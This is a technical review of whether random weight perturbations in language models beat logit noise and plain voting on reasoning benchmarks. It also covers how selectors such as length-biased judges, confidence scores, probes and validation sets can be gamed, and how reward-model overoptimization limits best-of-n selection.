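Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and ε(v) is a random number drawn once for each token in the vocabulary. Each member of the pool has its own set of random numbers, which it reuses at every step of every answer, and it always picks the token with the highest adjusted logit. Like changing the temperature, this is not an internal intervention.

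On MATH-500, with N = 1,000 and K = 50 for both kinds of noise, accuracy was 63.3% for the unmodified model, 74.7% with weight noise and 81.3% with logit noise. The test had 300 problems, so logit noise led by 20 of them. The table gives the results for OLMo on all seven tasks, in percent. Every method except the unmodified model votes over 50 answers, and N is the number of perturbed members scored before selection:

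| Task | Unmodified | Weight noise, N = 1,000 | Weight noise, N = 5,000 | Logit noise, N = 1,000 | Plain vote, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 (N = 2,000) | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
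| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 28.6 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Logit noise matched or beat weight noise on five of the seven tasks using a fifth as much search. The advantage of logit noise on MATH-500 shrank from 6.6 points to 0.6 when weight noise had five times as many members to choose from. Weight noise did better on the programming problems.

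A stricter comparison used Gan and Isola's own code, prompts and scoring, with N = 5,000 for both weight noise and logit noise, on four models and all seven tasks. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of the 28 model-task pairs. Logit noise was significantly better on three pairs, and the largest gap was 7.2 points, on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was significantly worse on three others, none involving a reasoning task, by up to 2.8 points. On MATH-500, OLMo scored 51.0% unmodified, 70.0% with weight noise and 72.7% with logit noise. These figures are lower than in the table mainly because this setting cut answers off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048.

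Methods described as "indistinguishable" may still differ. For the smallest Qwen model on MATH-500, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to +4.0 points, so either method could be modestly better. Three of the 22 ties come from USPTO, where both methods scored no better than always giving the most common answer.

Combining the two kinds of noise should help if they produce different useful answers. In nine of twelve tests, the combination did no better than the more effective kind alone. OLMo on MATH-500 was the only test where it beat both that kind, by three problems, and a control with two layers of logit noise, by one problem.

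Dufour and colleagues found an even clearer difference in image classification. They perturbed DINOv3, an image model with 6.7 billion parameters, and fitted a new classifier to each copy. On two datasets whose test images differ from the training images, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by at most one point. Adding noise to the class scores of one fixed classifier raised it by 6.2 and 5.0 points. Most of this gain came from correcting how often the classifier chose each class, since a single calculated correction gained 3.7 and 5.0 points without random search.

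### Voting with no perturbation

For the last column of the table, Dufour and colleagues took a vote over 50 ordinary samples, with no perturbations or selection. They fixed the temperature in advance at T = 0.7 for every task. On Countdown and OlympiadBench, this vote beat weight noise even when weight noise used N = 5,000.

In the original setting, the plain vote scored 92.0% on Countdown, 25 points higher than Gan and Isola reported for the same kind of baseline. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 56.1%, compared with their 12.8%. Gan and Isola's voting results are only two or three points above the unmodified models, as would happen if the vote were over nearly identical answers, so their baseline may have used too little randomness. Most of the apparent advantage of weight noise on these tasks disappears with the newer figures.

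They label their best-of-50 baseline as coverage, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K it is 65.4%, lower than the vote's 69.1%. Coverage cannot be lower than the accuracy of a vote on the same samples, so the unmodified model's coverage is uncertain in their comparison. Dufour and colleagues' results also concern votes.

Individually, the selected copies look much less like experts than the vote result suggests. On 200 held-out Countdown problems, Dufour and colleagues found that selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the unmodified model 67.7%. A vote over copies of about this quality reached more than 90% because the copies made different mistakes. Averaging the weights of the selected copies instead gave 68.4% on the Countdown test. Averaging cancels most independent noise but keeps any changes the copies share, so they seem to have shared few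 useful changes.

The best single copy gained 11 points on the examples used for selection but only 2.4 on the test. Luck could produce a gap this large, because if 2,000 equally good copies were each scored on 200 problems, the highest score would be about 11 points above the average.

Selection helped some weaker models. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the plain vote reached 34.3% at its best temperature, 0.12, compared with 37.4% for weight noise and 37.5% for logit noise. On MBPP, the smallest Qwen model scored 27.0% unmodified, 11.8% with voting at T = 0.7, and 27.2% with weight noise. Weak models need bad settings filtered out before the vote, but the settings don't have to be changes to the weights.

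### How small weight noise becomes logit noise

Dufour and colleagues explain the similar results with a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small change as proportional to its size. Let z(θ) be the logits that weights θ produce after a given text. For small σ,

z(θ + σε) ≈ z(θ) + σJε

The matrix J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that weight. Since ε is normally distributed, each logit's shift, which is the corresponding entry of σJε, is too. The shift has mean zero and a standard deviation of σ times the Euclidean norm of that token's row. Small Gaussian noise in the weights therefore acts as Gaussian noise in the logits.

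Tracing noise through one layer shows why its location matters so little. If a weight matrix W adds Wa to the hidden state, where a is the layer's current activation, then noise Δ in the matrix adds a further Δa. This acts like a steering vector in a random direction, and later layers carry the shift to the logits. Noise in the attention queries and keys first passes through the softmax, which weakens it, and these components recovered the smallest share of the gain, 85% to 89%.

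To test the approximation, Dufour and colleagues compared it with 32 real perturbations of OLMo, feeding the same Countdown answers to both. They looked only at positions where the noise changed the most likely token, and counted how often the approximation gave the same new token:

| Noise scale σ | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
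| 0.006 | 25.3% |

Gan and Isola's main experiments used σ = 0.001, where the agreement is 89.7%. They also used 0.002 and 0.003, where it is worse. Agreement on single tokens also overstates agreement on whole answers. If an answer had ten changed tokens and the misses were independent, the approximation would get all ten right only 34% of the time, and one mismatch can change the rest of the answer.

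The expert explanation is weakened by the fact that logit noise worked about as well as weight noise, despite being much cruder. Logit noise gives every token an independent shift that never varies, while the shift from weight noise varies with the text, because J does, and moves related tokens together. The linear approximation alone does not refute the idea of nearby experts, because every internal change affects the text through the logits, and a small change that made the model better at a task could also be close to linear.

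### One fixed draw or a new draw for every token

Ordinary sampling also amounts to adding noise to the logits. Sampling at temperature T is exactly equivalent to drawing a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) for each logit, adding T times that number to the logit, and picking the token with the highest result. Sampling redraws the noise at every token, whereas perturb-select-vote draws its noise once and keeps it.

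Gaussian noise behaves much like sampling at a temperature of about 0.83σ when two tokens are nearly tied, but when one token is far ahead, noise picks the other much less often than sampling does. The main tests on OLMo used σ = 2, which corresponds to T = 1.66. When two tokens are one logit apart, this noise picks the less likely one 36% of the time, compared with 35% for sampling at that temperature. When they are ten logits apart, the figures are 0.02% and 0.24%.

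Keeping the draw gives each member lasting habits. A member might favour "wait", and so check its work more often, or favour the marker that the grader expects before a final answer. Such habits could matter a great deal in these tests. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, Gan and Isola found that RandOpt only put the answer into the required format on 19.0% of all test questions, and corrected a wrong answer on 12.3%.

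Lasting differences between members also make selection possible. Dufour and colleagues prove that if the noise is redrawn for each question, a member's score on the examples contains no information about its next answer, so keeping the top scorers is the same as keeping members at random.

But a fixed draw also ties together decisions that ought to be separate. In one of their examples, an answer consists of two choices between tokens A and B. The model slightly prefers A at the first step and B at the second, by 0.4 logits each time, and AB is correct. With Gumbel noise at scale 1, the probabilities are:

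| Answer | New draw at each step | One fixed draw |
|---|---|---|
| AB (correct) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| AA | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| BB | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| BA | 0.16 | 0 |

A fixed draw that strongly favours A produces A at both steps, so a large vote returns the wrong answer, AA, while new draws would let AB win. The effect reverses if A is the more likely choice at both steps and AA is correct. A fixed draw then gives AA 60% of the time and new draws give it 36% of the time, so neither kind of noise is better in general.

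### What remains open

Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and Gan and Isola found that helpful perturbations become more common as models grow, up to 32 billion. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) provides some evidence at larger sizes. Models wrote programs for mathematical optimisation problems, an exact checker scored every program, and only the best one counted. With the same number of attempts on a problem posed by Erdős, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model found a better program through ordinary sampling at T = 1 than through weight noise without token sampling. The result was similar for a 20-billion-parameter model on the problem of packing circles into a square, where each attempt edited the best program so far. Keeping the program with the best exact score is close to best-of-n with a perfect selector,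 so these results extend the finding beyond votes. But Beck and colleagues ran each noise level only once and did not test logit noise.

Large or carefully directed interventions can have effects that a fixed logit bias cannot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer and added it to the hidden states on every input. On 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. In another test, the vectors made models reply with the last word of the input text 85% of the time. A fixed logit bias could not do this, because it favours the same tokens for every input. With an added vector, the layers above it do the part of the computation that depends on the text.

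These vectors were trained on labelled examples, and Gröger and colleagues did not use them to build candidate pools. Steering vectors they extracted without training scored about 1% on the last-word task. The case for a directed internal change is therefore stronger when the change can be trained for the task, and the logit-noise result should not count against that case.

Open-ended tasks are also untested. Perturb-select-vote needs labelled examples to score its members, and it needs answers it can compare to take a vote, which rules out essays and most conversations. A learned judge could replace the vote, but it might react differently to text from perturbed weights than to text from biased logits.

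### The case for experts in the weights

Dufour and colleagues accept that the weights around a pretrained model may have useful structure, but claim only that these gains don't require it. They thank Isola for feedback, though Gan and Isola do not appear to have published a reply. Gan and Isola's paper had already acknowledged that many of the gains were formatting fixes and that voting also helps the rival methods.

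In a small experiment on how pretraining creates variety, they trained networks to predict the next value of a curve, then added random noise to the weights 1,000 times. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, the perturbed networks continued a test line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. Noise did not help an untrained network, and it was unnecessary in one trained only on lines. The useful variety therefore came from what the network had learned. This result is compatible with both explanations because the experiment varied the pretraining but not where the noise was added.

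MIT's blog post *Iterative RandOpt* (July 2026) describes a way to turn the pool into a single model. The method selects the best perturbed copies, trains the original model on their answers, then perturbs the result and repeats the process. After four rounds, OLMo-3-7B answered 92.9% of GSM8K questions correctly with one answer each, while evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same computation. This is a practical advance on voting over 50 copies. The post came out three months before Dufour and colleagues' paper and does not compare the method with training on answers from ordinary sampling or logit noise, which might work just as well.

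A search that learns from earlier results might find experts that random perturbations miss. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimization, which uses past scores to predict which perturbation to try next. When the goal was a single model, 200 of these trials matched or beat 1,000 random ones in most settings. On Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bayesian optimization averaged 19.7% and random search 18.9%, compared with 15.5% for the original model. One of ten Bayesian optimization runs found a copy that scored 34.5%. This was probably not selection luck, because the copy also did well on the test, but later runs did not find it again.

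In the same experiments, voting helped more than picking the single best copy. On MATH-500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of 1,000 random copies scored 39.8%, slightly below the original's 41.0%, but a vote over the top 20 scored 53.6%. Cendra and colleagues compared only searches over weights, so their results do not show whether logit noise could have done as well.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that the gain could still come from an internal change, because random noise becomes an expert when it happens to reproduce the effect of a trained vector. This is more likely if a wide range of vectors works. In their search, 12 of 18 models had at least one noisy copy among the top 20 that still improved GSM8K accuracy on held-out problems, but on average only about a fifth of the top copies did. Across nine other behaviours, experts were more common where the workable range was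 wider, but even in the quarter of cases with the widest range, the search found an expert only 17% of the time. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared noise in all directions with noise limited to a few directions, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown. Each type of noise did better in two of four tests, and which one did better depended on the selector. Experts may exist near the original weights, but a good score on a small set of examples is an unreliable way to find them.

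### A checklist for a fair test

Anyone comparing an internal intervention with output sampling can avoid most of these problems with a few controls:

- **Use equal pools and limits.** Give both methods the same number of answers per question, the same number of settings to search and the same maximum answer length. Raising N from 1,000 to 5,000 added 6 points to weight noise on MATH-500, and the longer answer limit added 12 points to the unmodified model.
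- **Tune the temperature.** Do this on separate problems and, as Orly and colleagues did, for the pool size in question. For Dufour and colleagues' plain vote, the best temperature would have added up to 4.0 points for OLMo and up to 16.9 for weaker models.
- **Add noise at the output.** Include a pool with a fixed random logit bias per member, and tune its strength as carefully as that of the internal change. If this pool does as well, the internal change is unnecessary.
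- **Use the same selector.** If one pool has 200 labelled examples for choosing settings, the other should have them too. Also test randomly chosen members, to separate the effect of selection from that of variety.
- **Choose settings on enough examples.** In one of Cendra and colleagues' GSM8K searches, scores on 200 examples kept rising from about 80% to 88% while test accuracy stayed near 68%. With 1,000 examples, the best of nine runs improved from 71.0% to 73.5%.
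- **Check formatting separately.** Count correct answers with a lenient checker as well as the strict one, so that a repaired answer marker does not pass for better reasoning.
- **Test on enough problems.** If exactly one of the two methods is right on 12% of problems, a 95% interval for the difference is about ±4 points with 300 problems. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,150.

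## Choosing a selector and seeing how it is gamed

Using the same selector for both pools does not guarantee a fair comparison, because an intervention can change the candidates in a way that the selector scores wrongly. The candidate with the highest proxy score often leads partly because of an error in the score. A selector is gamed when it favours candidates that benefit from its errors, whether or not anyone intended this. With output sampling, the errors fall more or less at random across the pool, whereas an intervention can give every candidate it affects the same undeserved advantage.

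### Five kinds of selector

| Selector | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | A program can test the answer, as with code, formal proofs and number puzzles | Gaps in the tests let wrong answers through |
| Vote | Answers are short and easy to match | A rare correct answer loses |
| Learned judge reading text | Answers are open-ended, or no checker exists | Length, layout and tone affect the score |
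| Learned judge reading hidden states | The reasoning leaves no text | The intervention changes what the judge reads |
| Validation score | The same task recurs, and a persistent perturbation can be tested on labelled examples | Shortcuts and luck can produce a high score |

An exact checker is the best choice where one exists, but many benchmark checkers only compare the final answer with an answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Voting needs no training or labels, but an intervention applied to half the pool can produce enough identical wrong answers to win. A validation score is used to select an intervention before the question arrives, so it can't show whether a usually good intervention has failed on that question.

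A learned judge should at least beat a random pick from the same pool. In the Fractional Reasoning experiments by Liu and colleagues, this did not happen on the GPQA science questions with the unsteered DeepSeek-distilled model. Compared with a single answer, best-of-n scored slightly lower and a vote scored seven points higher, so the pool contained useful information that selection by the judge missed.

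### Judges that reward length

Fractional Reasoning produces longer answers as the steering strength α rises, so a selector that scores long answers too highly will tend to pick strongly steered candidates whether or not they are correct. At high strengths, Liu and colleagues saw signs of overthinking, which can make the final answer worse.

Suppose a judge gives a correct answer 0.10 extra points and adds 0.03 points for every 100 tokens. If two ordinary samples differ by 100 tokens, the longer one gains only 0.03, so the correct one usually wins. If steering makes a wrong answer 400 tokens longer than a correct one, the wrong answer gains 0.12 and wins. The judge is the same in both cases, but the steered pool varies more in length, which the judge wrongly rewards.

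In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a bias toward longer steps in process reward models, the kind of step-by-step judge used with Fractional Reasoning. They lengthened the steps of existing solutions by duplicating text or having a model rewrite it more wordily, without changing the meaning or correctness. The longer steps consistently received higher scores.

They then trained a second network to estimate how much of a score comes from length and wordy style. During training, they penalised the judge when its scores correlated with length and rewarded the second network when its output correlated with length. To score a new step, they subtract the estimated bias and a further penalty proportional to length from the judge's score. In best-of-16 on MATH-500 with solutions from Llama-3-70B, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. A length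 penalty alone shortened them by 11% and left accuracy unchanged. Averaged over two benchmarks, the full method gained 3.6 points with Llama and 1.1 points with each of two weaker models. All these candidates came from ordinary sampling, and the bias could reduce accuracy more when steering deliberately varies the candidates' length.

General-purpose language models can have a much stronger length bias when they act as judges. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a test in which a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one that another model has altered to look more appealing. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in only 3.9% of 920 pairs when the wrong one was longer. The figure was 48.0% when the wrong answer had a structured format, such as a numbered list, and 92.4% when it had a more positive tone.

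The same work remedies this by steering the judge: it averages the activity of selected attention heads over 80 labelled examples of the bias, then inserts those averages when the judge scores a new answer. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 1.4% to 78.4% on the length test. A LLaVA judge of the same size rose from 14.5% to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing. The examples had the same bias as the test, so these results do not show that the steered judge would resist an unanticipated bias.

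A judge can also be biased against longer text. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded individual reasoning steps, and the share it marked correct was about 30 percentage points too low for steps longer than 200 characters, compared with 7 to 10 points too low for shorter steps. Part of the difference arises because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where the judge was also harsher. With a judge like this, best-of-n would tend to favour the weakly steered, shorter candidates, and a standard length penalty would make the bias worse.

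How a judge combines its step scores also affects how it can be gamed. If it ranks each solution by its lowest-scoring step, as Zheng and colleagues did, padding every step raises the solution's overall score, but splitting the same reasoning into more steps gives the solution more chances to receive a low score.

The most direct check for length bias is to take answers of known correctness, lengthen them without changing their content, and score both versions. If the pools of steered candidates are labelled for correctness, the experimenter can also compare the average steering strength α of the chosen candidates with that of the correct ones. If the chosen candidates are more strongly steered, the selector is probably rewarding an effect of steering other than correctness. Correcting the score for length helps if the correction matches the judge's measured bias. Alternatively, the judge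 can compare only candidates of similar length, and a vote or a different judge can then decide among the winners.

### Confidence scores from a modified model

A model's own confidence can serve as a selector when no separate judge is available. One common score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. But an intervention changes these probabilities directly, so it can raise a candidate's score by making the model more confident without improving the answer.

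Suppose an intervention doubles every logit, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the earlier example with three tokens, this raised the leading token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. An answer made up of such leading tokens would have an average log-probability of −0.14 instead of −0.41. A selector that compares these averages would choose the modified model's copy over the original model's, even though the text is identical.

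The confidence a model expresses in words is also easy to change. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering reliably moves it up or down. The experimenters steered the model only while it was stating its confidence, and measured its accuracy on each question separately, from 50 sampled solutions. They used steering to make stated confidence match accuracy more closely, and reduced the calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its original size, but the same method could make a wrong candidate sound certain.

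*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a steering vector built from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, all of them correct. The vector therefore cannot represent the difference between right and wrong answers. A steering vector built for another purpose could accidentally overlap with this one and raise confidence along with whatever it was meant to change.

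The defence is to score all finished answers with the unmodified model:

s(y) = (1/L) Σ log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer y, x is the question, and p₀ is the probability that the unmodified model assigns to each token. Every candidate is then measured on the same scale, and identical texts always receive identical scores.

Interventions are often meant to find answers that the unmodified model almost never gives. Because p₀ tends to be low for these answers, selecting by s(y) can still discard them and bring back the usual mistake. An alternative is to show the unmodified model each finished answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. A model can recognise a solution that it would rarely have written, but this score is also biased. On the length test in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, the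 Qwen judge picked the correct answer only 17.7% of the time when it scored the two answers this way.

If only the modified model's scores are available, they need recalibrating with labelled examples for each intervention. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that researchers developed the standard confidence measures on models without interventions. It tests five measures on activation oracles, language models trained to interpret another model's hidden states. With enough labelled data, rescaling the probability of the answer word calibrated about as well as a method that needed twenty generations.

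Scoring one fixed text under every intervention in the pool shows whether the interventions affect a confidence score. Because the text does not change, any difference between the scores comes from the interventions.

### Judges that read hidden states

Some judges read the model's hidden states instead of its text. This is necessary for latent reasoning models such as COCONUT, whose thoughts are vectors. You et al. built a judge for COCONUT called LatentRM. They started from a copy of COCONUT and added a small component that outputs a score rₜ after each thought. The score of a whole line of reasoning is the sum of its thought scores.

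To make the training data, they ran COCONUT eight times on each problem in the GSM8K training set, with a dropout rate of 0.2. They then generated 128 random completions from every intermediate thought and labelled the thought with the share that reached the correct answer. They left out problems on which all the runs succeeded or all failed, since these have no mix of correct and incorrect runs to train the judge on.

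LatentRM learns by comparing the eight thoughts at the same step. A softmax turns their scores into shares that add up to 1, and training raises the shares of thoughts that more often led to correct answers. The table gives best-of-n accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K and on the version with larger numbers:

| Selector | GSM8K | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LatentRM | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Each thought judged on its own | 33.5 | 7.4 |
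| Thoughts labelled by their own run's final answer | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Untrained scorer | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.6 | 6.1 |

n is 8 in the text and in the label of the LatentRM row, but 32 in the table's caption. The repeated completions matter most. Without them, a bad thought gets a good label whenever its run recovers, and the resulting judge does worse than a vote. The full judge beats the vote by 1.8 points, or about 24 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

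The untrained scorer also gives a rough measure of how much dropout lowers accuracy. It picks more or less at random, so its 28.9% should be close to the accuracy of an average disturbed run. One undisturbed COCONUT run scores 34.0%, so dropout seems to lower accuracy by about five points per candidate. Most of LatentRM's improvement over the untrained scorer makes up for this loss, and its net gain over a single undisturbed run is 1.4 points.

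Larger pools added little in a further test, in which the number of thoughts varied between four and six. You et al. averaged the thought scores instead of adding them, so that longer reasoning would not score higher just for its length. Accuracy was 32.4% with one undisturbed run, 33.8% with best-of-4 and 34.0% with best-of-16.

LatentRM was trained on runs with dropout and tested at the same dropout rate, so its training data included the kind of hidden states it had to score. This isn't true of a judge trained on undisturbed runs, or of LatentRM if dropout is replaced with steering vectors.

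Steering can take hidden states far outside their usual range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering with the natural change in hidden states when a model switches tasks. At the layer tested, a steering vector the size of that natural change barely affected two models' answers. Only the usual, much larger vector changed the answers. Steering strong enough to work may therefore produce hidden states that a judge has never encountered.

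An intervention can also game a simple judge by changing its score directly. If the score is w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is a fixed direction, adding αv to h changes the score by α(w·v) regardless of the answer. When w and v are the same unit vector, the score rises by α.

Such a rise is weak evidence of a change in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used the same directions to detect concepts in text and to steer two Gemma models toward those concepts. Directions from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, scored a text with the concept higher than one without it about 94% of the time. As steering vectors, they averaged only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.89 for a prompt. Anyone who used the probe to check its own steering would have seen a large improvement that readers of the text could hardly notice.

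For models that write out their reasoning, the remedy is to run the unmodified model on the finished text and give the judge the resulting hidden states. Latent reasoning leaves no text to reread, so the experimenter has to train the judge on disturbances of the same type and strength as those in the pool. In both cases, the experimenter should check on labelled problems whether the score separates right from wrong answers within each intervention, because a judge that only separates one intervention from another is measuring the disturbance rather than correctness.

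### Shortcuts in a validation score

A validation score uses known answers rather than a learned judge, but a perturbed model can still score well without doing the task. Dufour and colleagues found an example on USPTO, where the model sorts chemical reactions into classes. The most common class makes up 31.9% of the test, and the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 6.3%. A copy that always named the most common class would therefore appear to be a fivefold improvement.

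Selection moved the model toward this shortcut. A vote over the selected weight perturbations named the most common class on 76% of the test items. It scored 24.9%, a gain of nearly 19 points, but naming that class every time would have scored 31.9%. If its predictions of that class were unrelated to the actual reactions, they would be right on 0.76 × 31.9%, or 24.2%, of all items, which is almost the entire score.

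The shortcut also affects the comparison between weight noise and logit noise. On USPTO with the larger OLMo model, logit noise was about three points more accurate than weight noise, but Dufour and colleagues point out that the model predicted the most common class more often with logit noise. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was lower with logit noise (26.7%) than with weight noise (29.7%).

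Either comparing the result with the score of a constant answer or counting how often the selected members give each answer will reveal this problem, with almost no extra work. To prevent it, the experimenter can select by balanced accuracy or use the same number of examples from each class. With k classes, a constant answer then scores only 1/k. Similar shortcuts exist outside classification. For example, if most questions in a yes-or-no test have the answer "yes", selection can favour a perturbation that makes the model agreeable.

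### Luck in the selection set

Even with a sound metric, the best of many perturbations will look better than it is. Take 1,000 perturbed models that all have a true accuracy of 66.6%, the score of unmodified OLMo on Countdown, and test each on 200 examples. If every result is independent, the standard deviation of a model's score is

√(0.666 × 0.334 / 200) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. To estimate the highest score, find the level z that all 1,000 models stay below with a probability of one half. Treating the scores as normally distributed, this requires

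Φ(z)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5

where Φ(z) is the probability that one model scores less than z standard deviations above the average. The solution is z = 3.2, so the best model typically appears 3.2 × 3.3, or about 11 points, better than the others. Its measured accuracy would be about 77%, although nothing about it is special.

Keeping many winners reduces the effect but does not remove it. The top 50 of the 1,000 would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so they would appear seven points better.

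In practice, luck is smaller than this because all the models answer the same 200 examples. An example that every model solves raises all their scores equally, and one that none solves lowers them equally. Neither can separate the models. If qᵢ is the chance that a perturbed model solves example i, the standard deviation between equally good models is

√(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / 200

and examples with qᵢ equal to 0 or 1 add nothing to the sum. Suppose the models always solve half the examples, never solve a sixth, and solve the remaining third half the time. Average accuracy is still about 67%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.0 points. The best of 1,000 then appears about 6.5 points better by luck, and the top 50 about four points.

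Measured scores are consistent with this smaller spread. When Dufour and colleagues added noise to one of the matrices that write to OLMo's hidden state, the noisy copies' scores on the 200 examples had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, which includes both luck and any real differences between the copies.

They also report that 92% to 98% of the copies with noise in certain other matrices beat the unmodified model on these examples. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every copy is compared with the same baseline score. If the unmodified model happened to miss six examples that equally good copies usually solve, its score would be three points too low. If the copies' scores had a spread of two points, about 93% of them would beat it.

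Real and lucky differences usually occur together. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and luck adds one of s, the share of a model's measured lead that should survive on new examples is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + s²)

If τ is 1 point and s is 2 points, the share is one fifth, so a model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. A loss this large could explain why the best single copy in Dufour and colleagues' Countdown test kept so little of its lead on new examples.

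An experimenter can check whether luck explains the scores by splitting the selection set in half and ranking the perturbations on each half. If the two rankings are unrelated, the scores reflect little besides luck. The usual defence is to rescore the best 50 or so perturbations on fresh examples and count only the new scores. A larger selection set also helps, but slowly, since halving the noise in the scores takes four times as many examples. The final accuracy has to be measured on a third set, because selecting on the second scores also favours lucky perturbations, though to a lesser degree.

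### One judge for choosing and grading

Testing on fresh examples corrects for lucky selection but not for a judge's consistent biases. If the same judge chooses the intervention and grades the final result, it rewards the same features both times. Suppose 14 steering strengths are equally good, but the judge is consistently biased for or against the style each one produces, and these biases have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. The strength with the most favorable bias will appear about 0.34 points better than average, no matter how many new questions are used.

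In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength for each concept by generating answers to ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. They used five instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to calculate the reported score. This split guards against picking a strength that scored well by luck, but not against picking one that exploits the judge's errors, because the same model graded both sets.

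Prompting and fine-tuning had no steering strength to choose, so each was scored on one answer per test instruction. Using the same judge for selection and scoring could therefore only help the steering methods. Prompting still averaged 0.89, against 0.54 for the best steering method and 0.24 for the common difference-of-averages recipe. Prompting's lead is more convincing because the shared judge favored steering.

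However, the small selection set lowers steering's scores. With five instructions, one answer can change the average for a steering strength by as much as 0.4, so the method will often miss the best strength. A larger set could raise the scores, though probably not enough to match prompting.

Selection also affects how the steering methods rank. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.17 in AxBench, compared with 0.62 for LoRA fine-tuning. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark by using labelled data to select and label the autoencoder features. Much of the original gap therefore came from the choice of features.

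The same problem arises in best-of-n when an experimenter reports the judge's score for the answer it picked. A better test is to have a second judge, built on a different model, grade both the chosen answer and a random one from the same pool. If the chosen answer leads by 0.34 on the first judge's scores but only 0.05 on the second's, most of the first lead probably reflects that judge's biases. Two judges can still share a bias, and many score longer answers higher, so people or an exact checker should grade at least a sample of the answers.

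## Limiting selection pressure against a learned judge

Choosing among interventions with a learned judge can bring back overoptimization, since the judge's errors matter more as the pool grows. The usual argument that best-of-n is a mild form of optimization also fails for a pool of interventions, because it depends on every candidate coming from the unmodified model. The published curves of true quality against pool size come from output sampling, so how often this causes problems in practice is unknown.

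### Judge score and true quality as the pool grows

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Best-of-n then picked answers by a small judge's score. As n grew, that score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. The curve fitted

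R(d) = d(a − bd)

where R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure, explained below, of how far selection moves the answers from those of the unmodified model), and a and b depend on the judge. The peak is at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger judges and more training data gave higher peaks.

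Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied true quality, and they trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. With n up to 8,192, the highest true quality at any pool size grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest judge, log M fitted almost as well, but both formulas mean that each tenfold increase in data buys only a modest gain. They also prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that

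gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Selecting harder than the data supports cannot raise this limit. In their model, the data contain no information about an answer that appears in none of the comparisons. Real judges do generalise to new answers, but intervened answers may be unlike anything in the training data.

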